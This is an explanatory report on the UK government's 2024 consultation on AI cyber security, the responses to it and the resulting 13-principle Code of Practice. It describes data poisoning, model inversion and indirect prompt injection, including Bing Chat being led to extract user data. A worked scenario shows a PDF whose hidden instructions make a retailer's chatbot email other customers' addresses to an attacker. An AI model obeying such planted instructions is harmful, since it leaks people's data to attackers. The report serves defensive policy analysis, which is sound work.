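# The UK's 2024 call for views on the cyber security of AI, and the Code of Practice that followed

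## What the government proposed in May 2024, and why

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran a public consultation, the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI, from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It sought comments on its draft voluntary code of practice for protecting AI systems from attack, and on a plan to turn the code into a global standard. DSIT received 123 responses and published a revised Code of 13 principles on 31 January 2025. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with members worldwide, issued a technical specification built on the Code in April 2025 and a European Standard that December.

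### Attacks that ordinary software does not face

Attackers of conventional software usually look for mistakes in the instructions people wrote. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, and a chatbot also follows instructions in text it receives while running. An attacker can therefore use the training data or that text to attack a system whose code has no errors.

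Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Someone who adds mislabelled messages to a spam filter's training data can teach it to let a certain kind of fraud through. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its conversations, and users sent it abuse until it became abusive too. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The Tay example comes from DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a risk assessment that the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University carried out for the department.

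In indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets a language model in use by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read for someone else. The model may follow the hidden instructions because it receives them and its proper instructions as one stream of text. In 2023 researchers showed that a web page open in the browser could make Microsoft's Bing Chat coax personal data out of its user, who had to do nothing except chat.

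In model inversion, an attacker studies a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) gives the example of facial recognition, where the reconstructed data may be somebody's face. The attacker doesn't need to break into the database that held the photographs. Evasion and extraction also recur in the evidence. In evasion, small changes to an input make a model misclassify it, and in extraction, an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers.

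Many vulnerabilities in AI systems, however, come at least partly from ordinary software weaknesses. Grant Thornton and the university listed 32 vulnerabilities and attributed 11 to AI alone, six to software alone (such as missing encryption) and 15 to both. These labels are rough, since the assessors counted as specific to AI insider threats, which also affect other systems.

### Scope

DSIT limited the consultation to risks to AI. Its consultation text, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, left AI safety in general, and cyber security risks that stem from AI, to other parts of government. Michelle Donelan (2024) made the same distinction in *Publication of the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a letter she wrote as Secretary of State to the chair of the Commons science committee. She left risks from the use of AI to the AI Safety Institute, which the government had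 set up in November 2023 to evaluate advanced models, and to the government's separate work on AI regulation. The commissioned research did not always keep to this limit. Its 32 vulnerabilities include insecure code suggested by programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which is a risk from AI rather than to it.

Within that boundary, the draft Code covered every AI technology, from fraud detectors to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). It applied throughout a system's life, from design and development to deployment and maintenance. The same text was therefore meant for both a two-person firm and a frontier laboratory. DSIT argued that much of an AI system's complexity lies outside the model, and it relied on a research finding that threats are broadly similar across AI technologies.

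### A code first, then a standard

DSIT planned to finalise a voluntary code, which had 12 principles in draft, and then submit it to ETSI as the basis of a global standard with matching wording. It wanted a global standard because attacks on AI cross borders, and because it thought the standards bodies already working on AI were paying too little attention to baseline security. It also hoped that certification firms could test products against the published standard and that developers could use security to stand out from their competitors. The department's earlier work on internet-connected consumer devices had also started with a voluntary code.

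The draft drew mainly on guidelines for secure AI development from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The NCSC published them in November 2023 with its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Agencies from 18 countries, including every G7 member, endorsed them (The Record, *AI systems 'subject to new types of vulnerabilities'*, 2023). NCSC (2023) advised readers to consider AI's new vulnerabilities alongside standard threats, and warned that security can become secondary when development moves fast.

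DSIT adopted the idea of "secure by design", which means that a technology's makers build security in from the start rather than leaving customers to add it. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, had warned in June 2023 of the dangers of retrofitting security into AI systems in years to come.

DSIT added a division of labour and a grading of duties. In the draft Code, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation, and "can" and "could" mark something possible. For example, developers "shall" test a system's security before release and "should" include adversarial testing in their evaluations. Standards bodies use the same vocabulary, which would make the text easier to hand over to them. Because the code was voluntary, a "shall" would bind only an organisation that claimed to follow it.

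The draft named four roles:

- Developers create an AI model or system, whether proprietary or open-source.
- System Operators deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure, or do so for other organisations under contract.
- Data Controllers control the permissions and the integrity of the data that a system uses.
- End-users are the employees and UK consumers who use the system. They had no duties under the draft, and DSIT defined them because the other three owed them information and protection.

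A company that builds a model and runs it in-house is both a Developer and a System Operator. The draft did not cover vendors that only sell other people's models, and DSIT referred them to separate codes on software and on cyber governance.

### The evidence

DSIT based its case on four commissioned studies. The best-known figures come from DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), for which the firm IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024, aiming for 50 in each of seven industry groups. Of these businesses, 239 used AI and 111 planned to. Among the 239 users, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, 40% had some and 13% were unsure. When IFF asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% expected none and 33% were unsure.

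IFF called 10,924 businesses to obtain those interviews, a response rate of 3%. It over-sampled large and medium-sized firms and did not weight the answers, so it cautioned that the results do not represent UK business as a whole. DSIT repeated the caution in a footnote. In his foreword to the original version of DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, Viscount Camrose, the junior minister, wrote that 47% of organisations using AI had no such practices, but did not include the caution.

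The 47% is also a poor measure of exposure. Nine in ten of the businesses had some general arrangement for managing cyber risk, and a tenth of those without AI-specific measures said their general measures covered AI. Having AI-specific practices is also weak evidence of protection. When IFF asked the 150 businesses that had such practices, or intended to, what they were, 29% did not know and 27% mentioned "firewalls for AI".

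For the risk assessment, Grant Thornton and the university described 22 attacks (they give the number as 23 in their own summary). Real attackers carried out only about five:

- users' corruption of Tay;
- a fraud in California, in which one man in wigs got past the identity checks of the company ID.me and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits;
- a $77 million tax fraud in Shanghai, in which two people deceived a facial recognition service;
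- a flood of altered ransomware samples on VirusTotal, a site where security firms share malware;
- a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch, a toolkit for building models, because it had the same name as a genuine one.

The last is a familiar kind of software attack that happened to hit an AI tool. Researchers or companies' own testers staged nearly all the rest, including every case of prompt injection. The interview evidence was also limited. The assessors invited 17 organisations and spoke to seven, one of which had deployed its own AI system. None of the client organisations had an incident response plan specific to AI.

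The two literature reviews explain why practical evidence was scarce. For *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast searched about 18,000 publications and closely analysed 415, including 323 academic papers. Most of the academic work took place in laboratories under unrealistic assumptions. In 60% of the papers the attacker knew the inner workings of the target model, and in 25% the attacker could easily interfere with its training. The team found no evaluation of a defence "in the wild" and no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions.

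Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University who also runs Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, collected 45 recommendations from 67 sources. DSIT took the overlap between sources as a sign that industry and governments agreed on the need for security requirements. Garraghan was more guarded, noting that the recommendations came from a narrow set of original sources and that several of the big frameworks cited one another. He also looked at what people had proposed in response to 23 reported attacks and weaknesses, fewer than 30% of which were actual incidents. In only 7% of cases had anyone examined whether a countermeasure worked, and in 40% the reports gave no recommendation. He noted that sources often set out what to do but gave little detail on how. These reservations are easier to credit because he had a commercial interest in finding a need for more security testing.

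The research gave fair evidence that AI systems have weaknesses of their own and that many buyers know little about them, but it gave much less reason to prefer a voluntary code to other remedies. None of the four studies compared policies or examined whether firms follow such codes. DSIT was counting on developers to compete on security, but 72% of the businesses interviewed for the survey expected no particular security features or were unsure, and a developer gains little by advertising what customers do not ask for. DSIT replied that a code and a standard would give buyers something definite to ask for and check, which was plausible but still a prediction in May 2024.

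### The alternatives that DSIT set aside

DSIT considered seven other measures against seven criteria, including cost, likely effectiveness, consistency with other countries' approaches and effect on innovation. It published a short rationale for each measure, without scores or cost estimates, and asked respondents for cost figures.

Regulation was the most far-reaching option. DSIT said it needed to understand the evidence more fully before legislating, and that the UK should first build international agreement on baseline requirements. It expected any future binding rules on AI to be narrow and to apply to the most powerful systems. Caution about writing defences into law was reasonable because so little was known about which ones work. This lack of knowledge also weakens the case for "shall" provisions in a code, although a voluntary code is easier to correct than a statute. DSIT kept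 regulation under consideration and proposed to monitor uptake of the code to help it decide whether to regulate.

DSIT did not propose certification at this stage, mainly because a certifier needs agreed requirements to certify against, and DSIT wanted international support for those first. It also thought that industry should lead any scheme, since companies in the UK and abroad already sold assurance services. This rationale is the most convincing of the seven because it makes the code a step towards certification.

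A third option was a form on which AI developers would tell customers what they had done to secure a product. This addressed the survey's findings more directly than any other option. DSIT dropped it after talking to stakeholders, saying it would burden organisations and might expose them to legal liability. DSIT also said the form would not necessarily improve practice as much as a code, but published no evidence for this.

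The other four were forms of advice:

- Guidance for businesses: the NCSC had already issued a good deal, and DSIT left this option open by asking whether respondents wanted more.
- Guidance for AI developers: the NCSC guidelines existed, and advice on a single stage of the lifecycle would have missed the risks in the others.
- Guidance for consumers: DSIT did not want the burden of staying safe to fall first on the consumer.
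- An awareness campaign for organisations and users: DSIT judged the code a stronger lever, since users would have less to do if the market adopted its requirements.

### The timetable

Donelan told the committee on 13 May 2024 that she would launch the consultation on 15 May at CyberUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, and that it would run for eight weeks, to 10 July. On 24 May, two days after the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election, officials extended it to 12 weeks, with a new closing date of 9 August. They gave no reason in the notice on the consultation's web page, DSIT's *Cyber security of AI* (2024).

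The 4 July election took place during the call for views. Labour replaced the Conservatives, so new ministers had to answer the responses their predecessors had asked for. DSIT had planned to send an updated code to ETSI in September 2024, which left less than eight weeks after the new closing date to read the responses and revise the text. National standards bodies would have a further chance to comment during ETSI's process.

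## What the respondents said, and how the government answered

Peter Kyle, Labour's Secretary of State for Science, kept the plan he had inherited. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), published with the revised Code, described "overwhelming support" for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Kyle told Parliament the same three days later in *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security of AI* (2025). Most respondents did want DSIT to go ahead, but DSIT drew conclusions their answers don't support about whether the rules should be mandatory and how detailed they should be.

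### Who answered, and how DSIT counted

Organisations sent 68% of the 123 responses. Of the individuals who responded, 44% were cyber security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Many of the organisations were trade or membership bodies, mostly from the UK and the US. Seventy-two organisations gave the location of their headquarters. Just over half of these (54%) named the UK and about a quarter (26%) North America, while Asia accounted for 11% and the rest of Europe for 7%. Two responses came from other parts of the UK government.

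DSIT did not report weighting the responses, so a trade association with hundreds of members apparently counted the same as one academic. Respondents were also self-selected. The percentages therefore cover only those who responded and cannot measure opinion across the industry.

Respondents could skip most questions, so the totals vary.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
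| Do you agree with the two-part plan? | 80% | 11% | 9% | 116 |
| Should the Code include this principle? (asked of each of the 12) | 83–90% | 5–9% | 6–9% | 101–108 |
| Do you agree with the four roles? | 62% | 29% | 8% | 109 |
| Is there enough detail to improve security? | 45% | 32% | 23% | 107 |
| Is anything missing from the Code? | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100 |
| Would the requirements have costs or other impacts for you? (organisations only) | 62% | 15% | 23% | 65 |
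| Do you agree with the analysis of alternatives? | 64% | 20% | 15% | 98 |

DSIT sorted the written comments into themes. It called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question mentioned it, and "less commonly cited" otherwise. Thirty-two respondents gave reasons for their view of the two-part plan, so five people were enough to make a theme "frequently cited". DSIT acknowledged that many themes came from small numbers of respondents, but did not publish the count for each. One of its totals also looks wrong. It reported explanations from 28 people who rejected its analysis of alternatives, but only 20% of 98 respondents, or about 20 people, had rejected it.

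### What the percentages support

The 80% came from a single yes-or-no question that combined a voluntary code, a global standard and the choice of ETSI to write it. Respondents had to give one answer for all three, even if they liked one part and disliked another. For example, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, answered yes but recommended mandatory rules in its *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (2024). The 80% is good evidence that respondents wanted DSIT to continue, but weak evidence that they preferred voluntary rules to compulsory ones.

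Support for the principles has a similar limit, because a respondent could think a code should mention supply chains and still want different wording, or no new code at all. For most principles, the most common comments were requests for new provisions or changes to existing ones. DSIT's *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* still cites both sets of figures in its introduction as evidence of support for the final text.

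On the level of detail, DSIT wrote that "a majority indicated that there was sufficient detail". Yes was the most common answer, but at 45% it was not a majority. Nearly all of those who answered yes also left a comment, and their most common request was for more detail or guidance. DSIT cited support for the existing level of detail as a reason not to add sub-provisions. Its other reason, that it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, is sound without that claim. DSIT met the requests for guidance by commissioning the Implementation Guide from Kainos, an IT company.

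The four roles had less support than the principles. Many respondents objected to the name "Data Controller", which already has a legal meaning in data protection, and DSIT changed it to "Data Custodian". Respondents most often asked DSIT to add more groups. BCS suggested internal auditors and society at large, and DSIT added a category for people and technologies that AI systems affect indirectly.

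### The case for mandatory rules

BCS wanted companies to report breaches, and to report on their risks every quarter. Steve Sands, who chairs its information security group, said that under voluntary rules "a substantial part of the market will choose not to do it". Nicola Martin, who chairs its software testing group, saw a particular risk that small firms would ignore the Code because they would expect it to slow innovation.

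The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents English councils, called for a mandatory standard and independent certification of suppliers. It responded jointly with Socitm and iNetwork, two membership bodies for people and organisations that run public services. The LGA doubted that developers would compete on security as DSIT hoped, because a few large companies dominate the market and councils have less power to demand better security. Many councils also lack the staff to check suppliers' assurances. In the LGA's survey, 63% of responding councils bought AI from outside suppliers, but only 18% had a policy or contract clause that made suppliers declare their use of AI. These findings fit the results of DSIT's business survey.

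Some members of techUK, the trade association for the UK technology sector, also doubted that a voluntary code would influence the companies that most needed it. In its full response, techUK cited the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as an example of regulation that can change behaviour. It also warned that turning a voluntary code into law could be slow, estimating that this had taken about eight years for internet-connected consumer products.

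DSIT replied that only a minority wanted mandatory requirements and that there was "clear support" for the two-part plan. BCS was among the plan's supporters, so that support does not settle whether requirements should be mandatory. DSIT again put international agreement first, and it pointed to the government's promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI. Most developers and operators would still be covered only by the voluntary Code. DSIT had earlier argued for waiting because the evidence was thin, which was a better reason.

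### The case for a voluntary code and an ETSI standard

Supporters of DSIT's plan thought AI security lacked an agreed minimum standard. Adam Leon Smith, an AI standards specialist on the BCS panel, said there was an accepted baseline for securing a Windows server but none for machine-learning models, even types that are decades old.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) supported the voluntary Code as a step towards a global standard. Some of its members check AI systems for other organisations and need a published standard to check them against. HackerOne, a company that sells security testing by outside hackers, also welcomed the proposal. *Aligning Global Standards*, by Woolslayer and Booth, reports that HackerOne's submission stressed staff training, processes for reporting vulnerabilities, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.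 Both ACCA's members and HackerOne could gain work from a standard, so their support carries less weight than support from firms that would only bear the cost.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional society for engineers, supported the Code, but with more reservations. Its *Cybersecurity of AI* (2024) called the Code "a sensible mechanism", but in its full answers the IET objected that the draft treated basic and advanced AI alike, and critical systems the same as consumer apps. It preferred a framework bringing together all the relevant standards, like the Cyber Security Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

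Respondents also disagreed about the choice of ETSI. DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. Smith added that ETSI would bring in contributors from around the world and that its work suited Europe's approach to product safety. One techUK member thought the US and China were very unlikely to accept a standard from a European body. This member thought most market demand was for NIST's approach and suggested working directly with NIST instead. The IET wanted the UK to align with work at the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It warned that standards can take years and suggested considering interim requirements.

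Free publication helps small firms, and speed matters in a field that changes this quickly, but neither addresses the concern that American companies might not adopt the resulting standard. DSIT said it was working with the US and would stay active in other standards bodies, but did not explain how it would get an ETSI standard accepted in the US.

### The case against a new national code

The clearest opposition came from techUK (2024), which has more than 1,000 member companies. It reported that some members agreed with the two-part plan, but that most of those who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code on AI security.

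These companies accepted that AI has some risks of its own, but they objected, in techUK's full response, that much of the draft repeated ordinary software security. An incident management plan, for instance, is good practice for any system. Most members wanted the government to encourage the use of existing standards and then identify what else AI needed. They named ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, and NIST's framework for secure software development, for which NIST had already drafted an AI supplement. Standards bodies could add controls for AI during their normal revisions.

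techUK's members also objected to the form of the draft. Under the BSI's rules, they said, a code of practice contains recommendations, and a document with requirements is a standard. Such a document should go through a standards body's procedures for handling comments and keeping the text up to date. They also thought the draft too immature to become an international standard, since it lacked practical help such as case studies. In their view, DSIT had written something too demanding for a code and too thin for a standard.

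techUK's response is not a reliable measure of industry opinion either. techUK did not say how many members contributed, and said the election and summer holidays had made it harder to involve as many as usual. Technology companies also have an interest in avoiding new requirements. Even so, one trade association can pass on the objections of many companies, and DSIT's 11% for "no" does not measure how many companies shared them.

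DSIT acknowledged that some respondents wanted it to concentrate on work being done elsewhere, and promised to keep contributing to that work while it pursued the ETSI standard. It did not reply to the argument that a code with requirements is already a standard. It added a scope section and a glossary to bring the Code's structure closer to that of a standard.

### Overlapping codes

DSIT was preparing several cyber security codes. It called this a modular approach, in which an organisation combines the codes that suit its business. DSIT expected anyone following the AI code to also follow its codes on software and on cyber governance.

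techUK argued that AI is software, so the software code should fit inside the AI one. As drafted, the two were "almost completely different from the principles on down", and a company would have to work hard to use them together. Councils had the same problem as buyers. The LGA described a "cluttered and confusing landscape" of codes and standards, and said that councils had been asking for a single standard to show what they should expect from software suppliers.

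DSIT classed confusion over the codes as a less common theme and said officials were working on a consistent message. That label probably understates the problem, because the complaint came from bodies that represent both sellers and buyers. Small firms without a compliance team would find overlapping codes hardest to manage, and small firms were the group DSIT most wanted the Implementation Guide to help.

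### Costs and skills

DSIT had asked for figures on cost. About 40 of the 65 organisations that answered expected financial or other impacts, and 35 described them, but very few supplied data, partly because so many respondents were membership bodies. techUK said it was not best placed to answer, and BCS chose "don't know". ACCA listed staff time, outside advisers, higher prices from suppliers and compliance monitoring, but gave no figures.

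DSIT replied that it believed the harm from a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security. That may be true for many organisations, but DSIT gave no figures for the cost of compliance, the likelihood of an attack or how much the Code would reduce that likelihood. DSIT also argued that early adopters would already meet at least part of the later standard, which would save them some work.

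Several respondents raised concerns about skills. In the LGA's survey, 72% of responding councils said their workforce was not very ready, or not at all ready, for AI. The IET cited its 2023 survey of employers, in which 31% said AI would be important to growth in their sector. Half of those employers lacked the necessary skills. techUK feared that another national code would spread a scarce group of specialists more thinly. DSIT commissioned a study of the UK market, which found a significant number of companies selling services relevant to the Code. Those services would help organisations that can pay for them, but the councils in the LGA's survey named lack of funding as one of their three biggest barriers to using AI.

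### Requests outside the scope

Half of the 100 respondents who answered thought something was missing from the Code. Many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety. The IET, for example, asked for provisions on biases that could lead to unfair profiling. techUK's members were divided. One noted that the draft did not mention bias, while others wanted the Code to cover only security and direct readers elsewhere for other issues.

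DSIT rejected these additions because other teams and laws covered them. It referred respondents to its Responsible Technology Adoption Unit for bias, to the Online Safety Act for harmful content and to the AI Safety Institute for the risks of advanced models. The decision kept the Code within the limits DSIT had set in May 2024, and a longer Code would have been harder for small firms to use. DSIT did accept a request to cover the end of a system's life, which became the 13th principle.

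Safety is harder to separate from security when AI controls a machine. The IET pointed out that the government's risk assessment had no examples involving autonomous vehicles, where an attack could cause physical harm. It also asked who would count as the end-user of a driverless tractor, and who would be the Data Controller if the tractor kept learning as it worked. DSIT did not address these questions about how to apply the Code's roles in its response.

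## What the Code of Practice asks for, and how it differs from the draft

The Code that DSIT published in January 2025 has 72 numbered provisions, one fewer than the draft, but more of them are requirements. The number containing a "shall" rose from 43 to 49, and the Code's other 23 provisions are recommendations.

The 13 principles follow the five phases of a system's life.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible | One key duty |
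|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Include AI security in staff cyber security training |
| Design | 2. Design your AI system for security as well as functionality and performance | Developers, System Operators | Give the system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Design | 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to your AI system | Developers, System Operators | Reassess threats whenever a setting changes |
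| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility for AI systems | Developers, System Operators | Where human oversight is a safeguard, build technical measures to support it |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect your assets | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Keep a full inventory of assets |
| Development | 6. Secure your infrastructure | Developers, System Operators | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
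| Development | 7. Secure your supply chain | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use |
| Development | 8. Document your data, models and prompts | Developers | Keep an audit trail of the system's design |
| Development | 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | Developers, System Operators | Test security before release and before deployment |
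| Deployment | 10. Communication and processes associated with End-users and Affected Entities | No one named, but the duties fall on System Operators and Developers | Tell End-users how the system will use and store their data |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations | Developers, System Operators | Provide security updates where possible |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor your system's behaviour | Developers, System Operators | Log system and user actions |
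| End of life | 13. Ensure proper data and model disposal | Developers, System Operators | Delete data and configuration details securely when retiring a system |

Most provisions set a duty but don't specify how to meet it. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for almost every provision, describing what four kinds of organisation might do: one that builds a chatbot on another company's model, a software firm with a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large language model, and a small organisation that releases a model openly. Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos, wrote the guide, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.

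Some of the examples are precise, such as the one in which the chatbot's operator fixes critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours and low-risk ones within 30 days. Others let small teams record their risk assessments on a wiki page instead of setting up a formal governance process. All the examples are optional. Sotiropoulos also left out any method for checking compliance, because standards bodies write such methods separately.

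### Five roles, and who is exempt

Developers now include anyone who adapts a model as well as anyone who creates one, so a firm that trains an open model further on its own data is a Developer. The definition of System Operators barely changed.

The new name "Data Custodian" avoids confusion with the "data controller" in data protection law, who decides why and how to use personal data. The role in the Code covers any data an AI system depends on, personal or not, and several organisations can hold it for the same system. DSIT consulted the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, about the new term. It also widened the definition to include whoever sets the policies for using and managing the data.

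The draft exempted end-users from any duties. DSIT removed that exemption, and provision 5.4 now lists them among those who "shall" protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. An employer can make this a rule for its staff, but its meaning for consumers is unclear because they are unlikely ever to claim to follow the Code.

The fifth role, "affected entities", has a faulty definition. It covers people and technologies "that are not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes someone whose loan application is rejected by a model and includes people the system has never touched. DSIT used the same wording in its response, even though it said there that respondents had asked it to cover consumers and technology that AI does affect. DSIT probably meant anyone who is affected by a system without using it. The mistake has limited consequences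 because only provision 10.3 mentions these entities, in a recommendation to support them during and after a security incident.

Unlike the draft, the Code exempts academics who build and test systems only for research and will never deploy them. A team that later decides to release its prototype could have trouble, since it would have to meet the design and development provisions after building it. The draft excluded firms that only resell models or components, but DSIT now says they are "not likely" to be in scope.

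### Where the Code became stricter

The Code now requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others, so that recipients can check they have the genuine files. The draft only recommended that Developers record hashes or signatures in their documentation. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. Sotiropoulos suggests that a small developer post hashes on its own website as well as on the site that hosts the model, so that an attacker who swapped the model would have to alter both sites. A hash gives no protection against poisoning that happened before the developer calculated it.

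Logging also became a requirement. The draft recommended that System Operators log all inputs and outputs, within the limits of data protection law, whereas the Code requires them to log "system and user actions". DSIT described this as a slight amendment to clear up confusion about the words "inputs and outputs", and did not mention that it had turned a recommendation into a requirement. For a chatbot, Sotiropoulos advises logging details such as timestamps and session IDs, but not full prompts and replies unless they are anonymised or the operator needs them for troubleshooting. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator may then lack the text that caused an incident. The Code still only recommends analysing the logs.

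A new provision, 5.4.2, covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Where weights or training data could be confidential, Developers must put in place "proportionate protections", a phrase DSIT did not define. Sotiropoulos's examples range from encryption and restricted access to a separate, isolated store for a large provider's weights. The loose wording suits organisations of any size, but customers cannot tell from a company's claim of compliance how well it guards its model.

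Several other duties also grew:

- System Operators must test a system before deploying it. The draft gave testing mainly to Developers.
- They must tell End-users about a system's limitations and likely failures, which was a recommendation in the draft.
- They must apply controls to the risks they identify, also a recommendation before, although they can still weigh the cost and their own tolerance for risk.
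- Developers and System Operators must test and maintain their incident plans, and must have a recovery plan too. In the draft they only had to create an incident plan.

Principle 13, on disposal, is entirely new. Under 13.2, an organisation that retires a model or system must involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. Provision 13.1 is poorly worded. It requires an organisation that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model or training data to "securely dispose of these assets". This makes sense for a seller that should not keep copies, but a company that shares ownership with a partner would have to destroy what it had just agreed to share. DSIT probably meant leftover copies, but the wording does not make this clear, so an auditor would have to guess.

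### Where it became looser

The largest cut from the draft is in Principle 4, which originally covered decisions about user interactions in light of AI's particular risks. Its first provision required Developers and System Operators to put effective safeguards around a model's outputs "through non-AI components and processes". One example would be an ordinary program that blocks any refund above a fixed sum, whatever the model recommends. They could also use trained human oversight.

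DSIT rewrote Principle 4 to focus on human responsibility because some respondents had misread it and others found it burdensome. In the Code, provision 4.1 recommends building systems so that people can oversee them, and 4.2 recommends making outputs easy for people to assess. Only 4.3 is a requirement. Organisations that rely on human oversight to control a risk must build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. No provision now specifically requires safeguards outside the model, even though a fixed rule outside the model keeps working after an attacker has fooled the model.

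The new provision 2.2 partly fills the gap. It requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. No one can fully guarantee this, and DSIT accepts in provision 3.4 that AI systems will carry a higher risk even with controls in place. Sotiropoulos reads 2.2 more practically, as a duty to assume that some attacks will succeed and plan to contain them.

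DSIT dropped the draft's recommendation of red teaming or other adversarial testing from the Code. Respondents had called the testing provisions too prescriptive, and DSIT noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The lack of a framework is a fair reason not to make red teaming compulsory, but a weak one for no longer recommending it. Sotiropoulos still suggests it in the Implementation Guide. Using independent testers is still a "should" in the Code, but without the draft's qualifier "where possible".

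The draft required System Operators to be able to restore a compromised system to a known good state. The Code requires them to have disaster recovery plans that account for attacks on AI, but only recommends that they be able to restore the system. Sotiropoulos explains that the change was made because restoring a clean version may not always be possible, and the developer may have to train a new model.

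For public training data, the draft required Developers and Data Controllers to validate that the data would not compromise security. Developers must now document where they got it, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. Recording each source's web address and the time of collection is a recommendation. This is less protective on paper but more realistic, because poisoned data usually comes to light after training, if at all. When someone reports a poisoned web page, a Developer with good records can check whether it used that page. Developers must also still check and sanitise data in general. (Anyone tracing these changes should work from the Code itself, since DSIT placed this provision at 7.3 in its response and it is actually 8.2.)

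DSIT also removed the six-monthly review of training content to avoid being prescriptive. It removed End-users' right to opt out of additional model functions, which would have been difficult to offer with open-source models.

### A chatbot that reads a malicious document

Suppose a retailer builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's language model. The chatbot reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The retailer connects the chatbot to its order records and lets it send email. Customers use it to track orders, and staff use it to summarise complaints.

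- The model company is a Developer.
- The retailer is a Developer, because it created the chatbot system, and a System Operator, because it deployed it.
- The retailer is the Data Custodian for its order records. Whoever controls the data used to train the model is a Data Custodian too.
- Staff and UK customers are End-users. Customers abroad are not, under the Code's definition.
- Someone whose address is in the records because a friend sent them a present is probably an affected entity.

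An attacker sends a complaint with a PDF attached. The PDF contains hidden instructions for the chatbot to collect other customers' addresses and email them to the attacker. A member of staff then asks the chatbot to summarise the complaint.

This is indirect prompt injection, which DSIT names in the Code's introduction but in none of the 72 provisions. The retailer has to identify it through the threat analysis required by provision 3.1. The examples in 3.1 are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). A small firm that checked only these would miss the attack. Sotiropoulos fills this gap well by treating prompt injection through uploaded PDFs as a standard risk for a chatbot.

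Before building, the retailer must assess the risks of the outside model (2.4) and carry out due diligence on the company behind it (2.7). Sotiropoulos suggests asking the provider for evidence that it complies with the Code. In one of his examples, a chatbot firm changes provider after the first refuses to include contract terms on encryption and the use of customer data. A small retailer may have no such choice, a problem councils told DSIT they had with their own suppliers. If a Developer knows of a threat it cannot fix, it must tell System Operators, who must tell End-users (3.2).

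The most useful provision here is 2.6, on limited permissions. If the chatbot can open only the order under discussion and email only the customer who placed it, the hidden instruction can do little harm. Sotiropoulos advises listing every connection and permission and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. He also suggests examining what happens if the chatbot uses its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose.

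The retailer must also check and sanitise inputs (5.4.1). Filtering can catch some hidden instructions, but Sotiropoulos claims only that it reduces the risk. The retailer must test the chatbot before launch (9.2), and Sotiropoulos recommends including malicious PDFs in the test.

If the attack succeeds anyway, the retailer needs its logs (12.1) and its incident plan (6.5). It might turn off automated replies while it investigates. If it disables email to stop the attack, it has to tell End-users about the change (10.2.2).

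The retailer decides for itself how narrow the permissions should be, how hard to test and how much risk to accept. In Sotiropoulos's example, an organisation rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for a tool that summarises internal documents. The retailer's chatbot also summarises documents, but this document came from a stranger and the chatbot can reach customer records, so a low rating would be a mistake. A firm could still choose the low rating, record it and claim to have followed the process.

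### How well the provisions fit AI agents

AI agents choose their own actions and carry them out through other systems. None of the provisions mentions agents, but provision 2.6 applies to them directly. Sotiropoulos introduces it by warning that agents' actions are not fully predictable, that an attacker may be able to steer them, and that anyone who gives agents accounts or access should take "extreme care". Limiting permissions is a sound basis for securing agents because it does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

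The test in 2.6 is the weak point because it allows whatever permissions the system needs "for functionality". This works for a chatbot that tracks orders, but a general office assistant may need to read private files, open messages from strangers and send email. Each permission is easy to justify, but together they allow an instruction hidden in a message to make the assistant send the files to an outsider. The provision does call for a risk assessment, and a careful assessor would consider the permissions together, as Sotiropoulos recommends. But an assessor could also approve them one at a time and still claim to comply.

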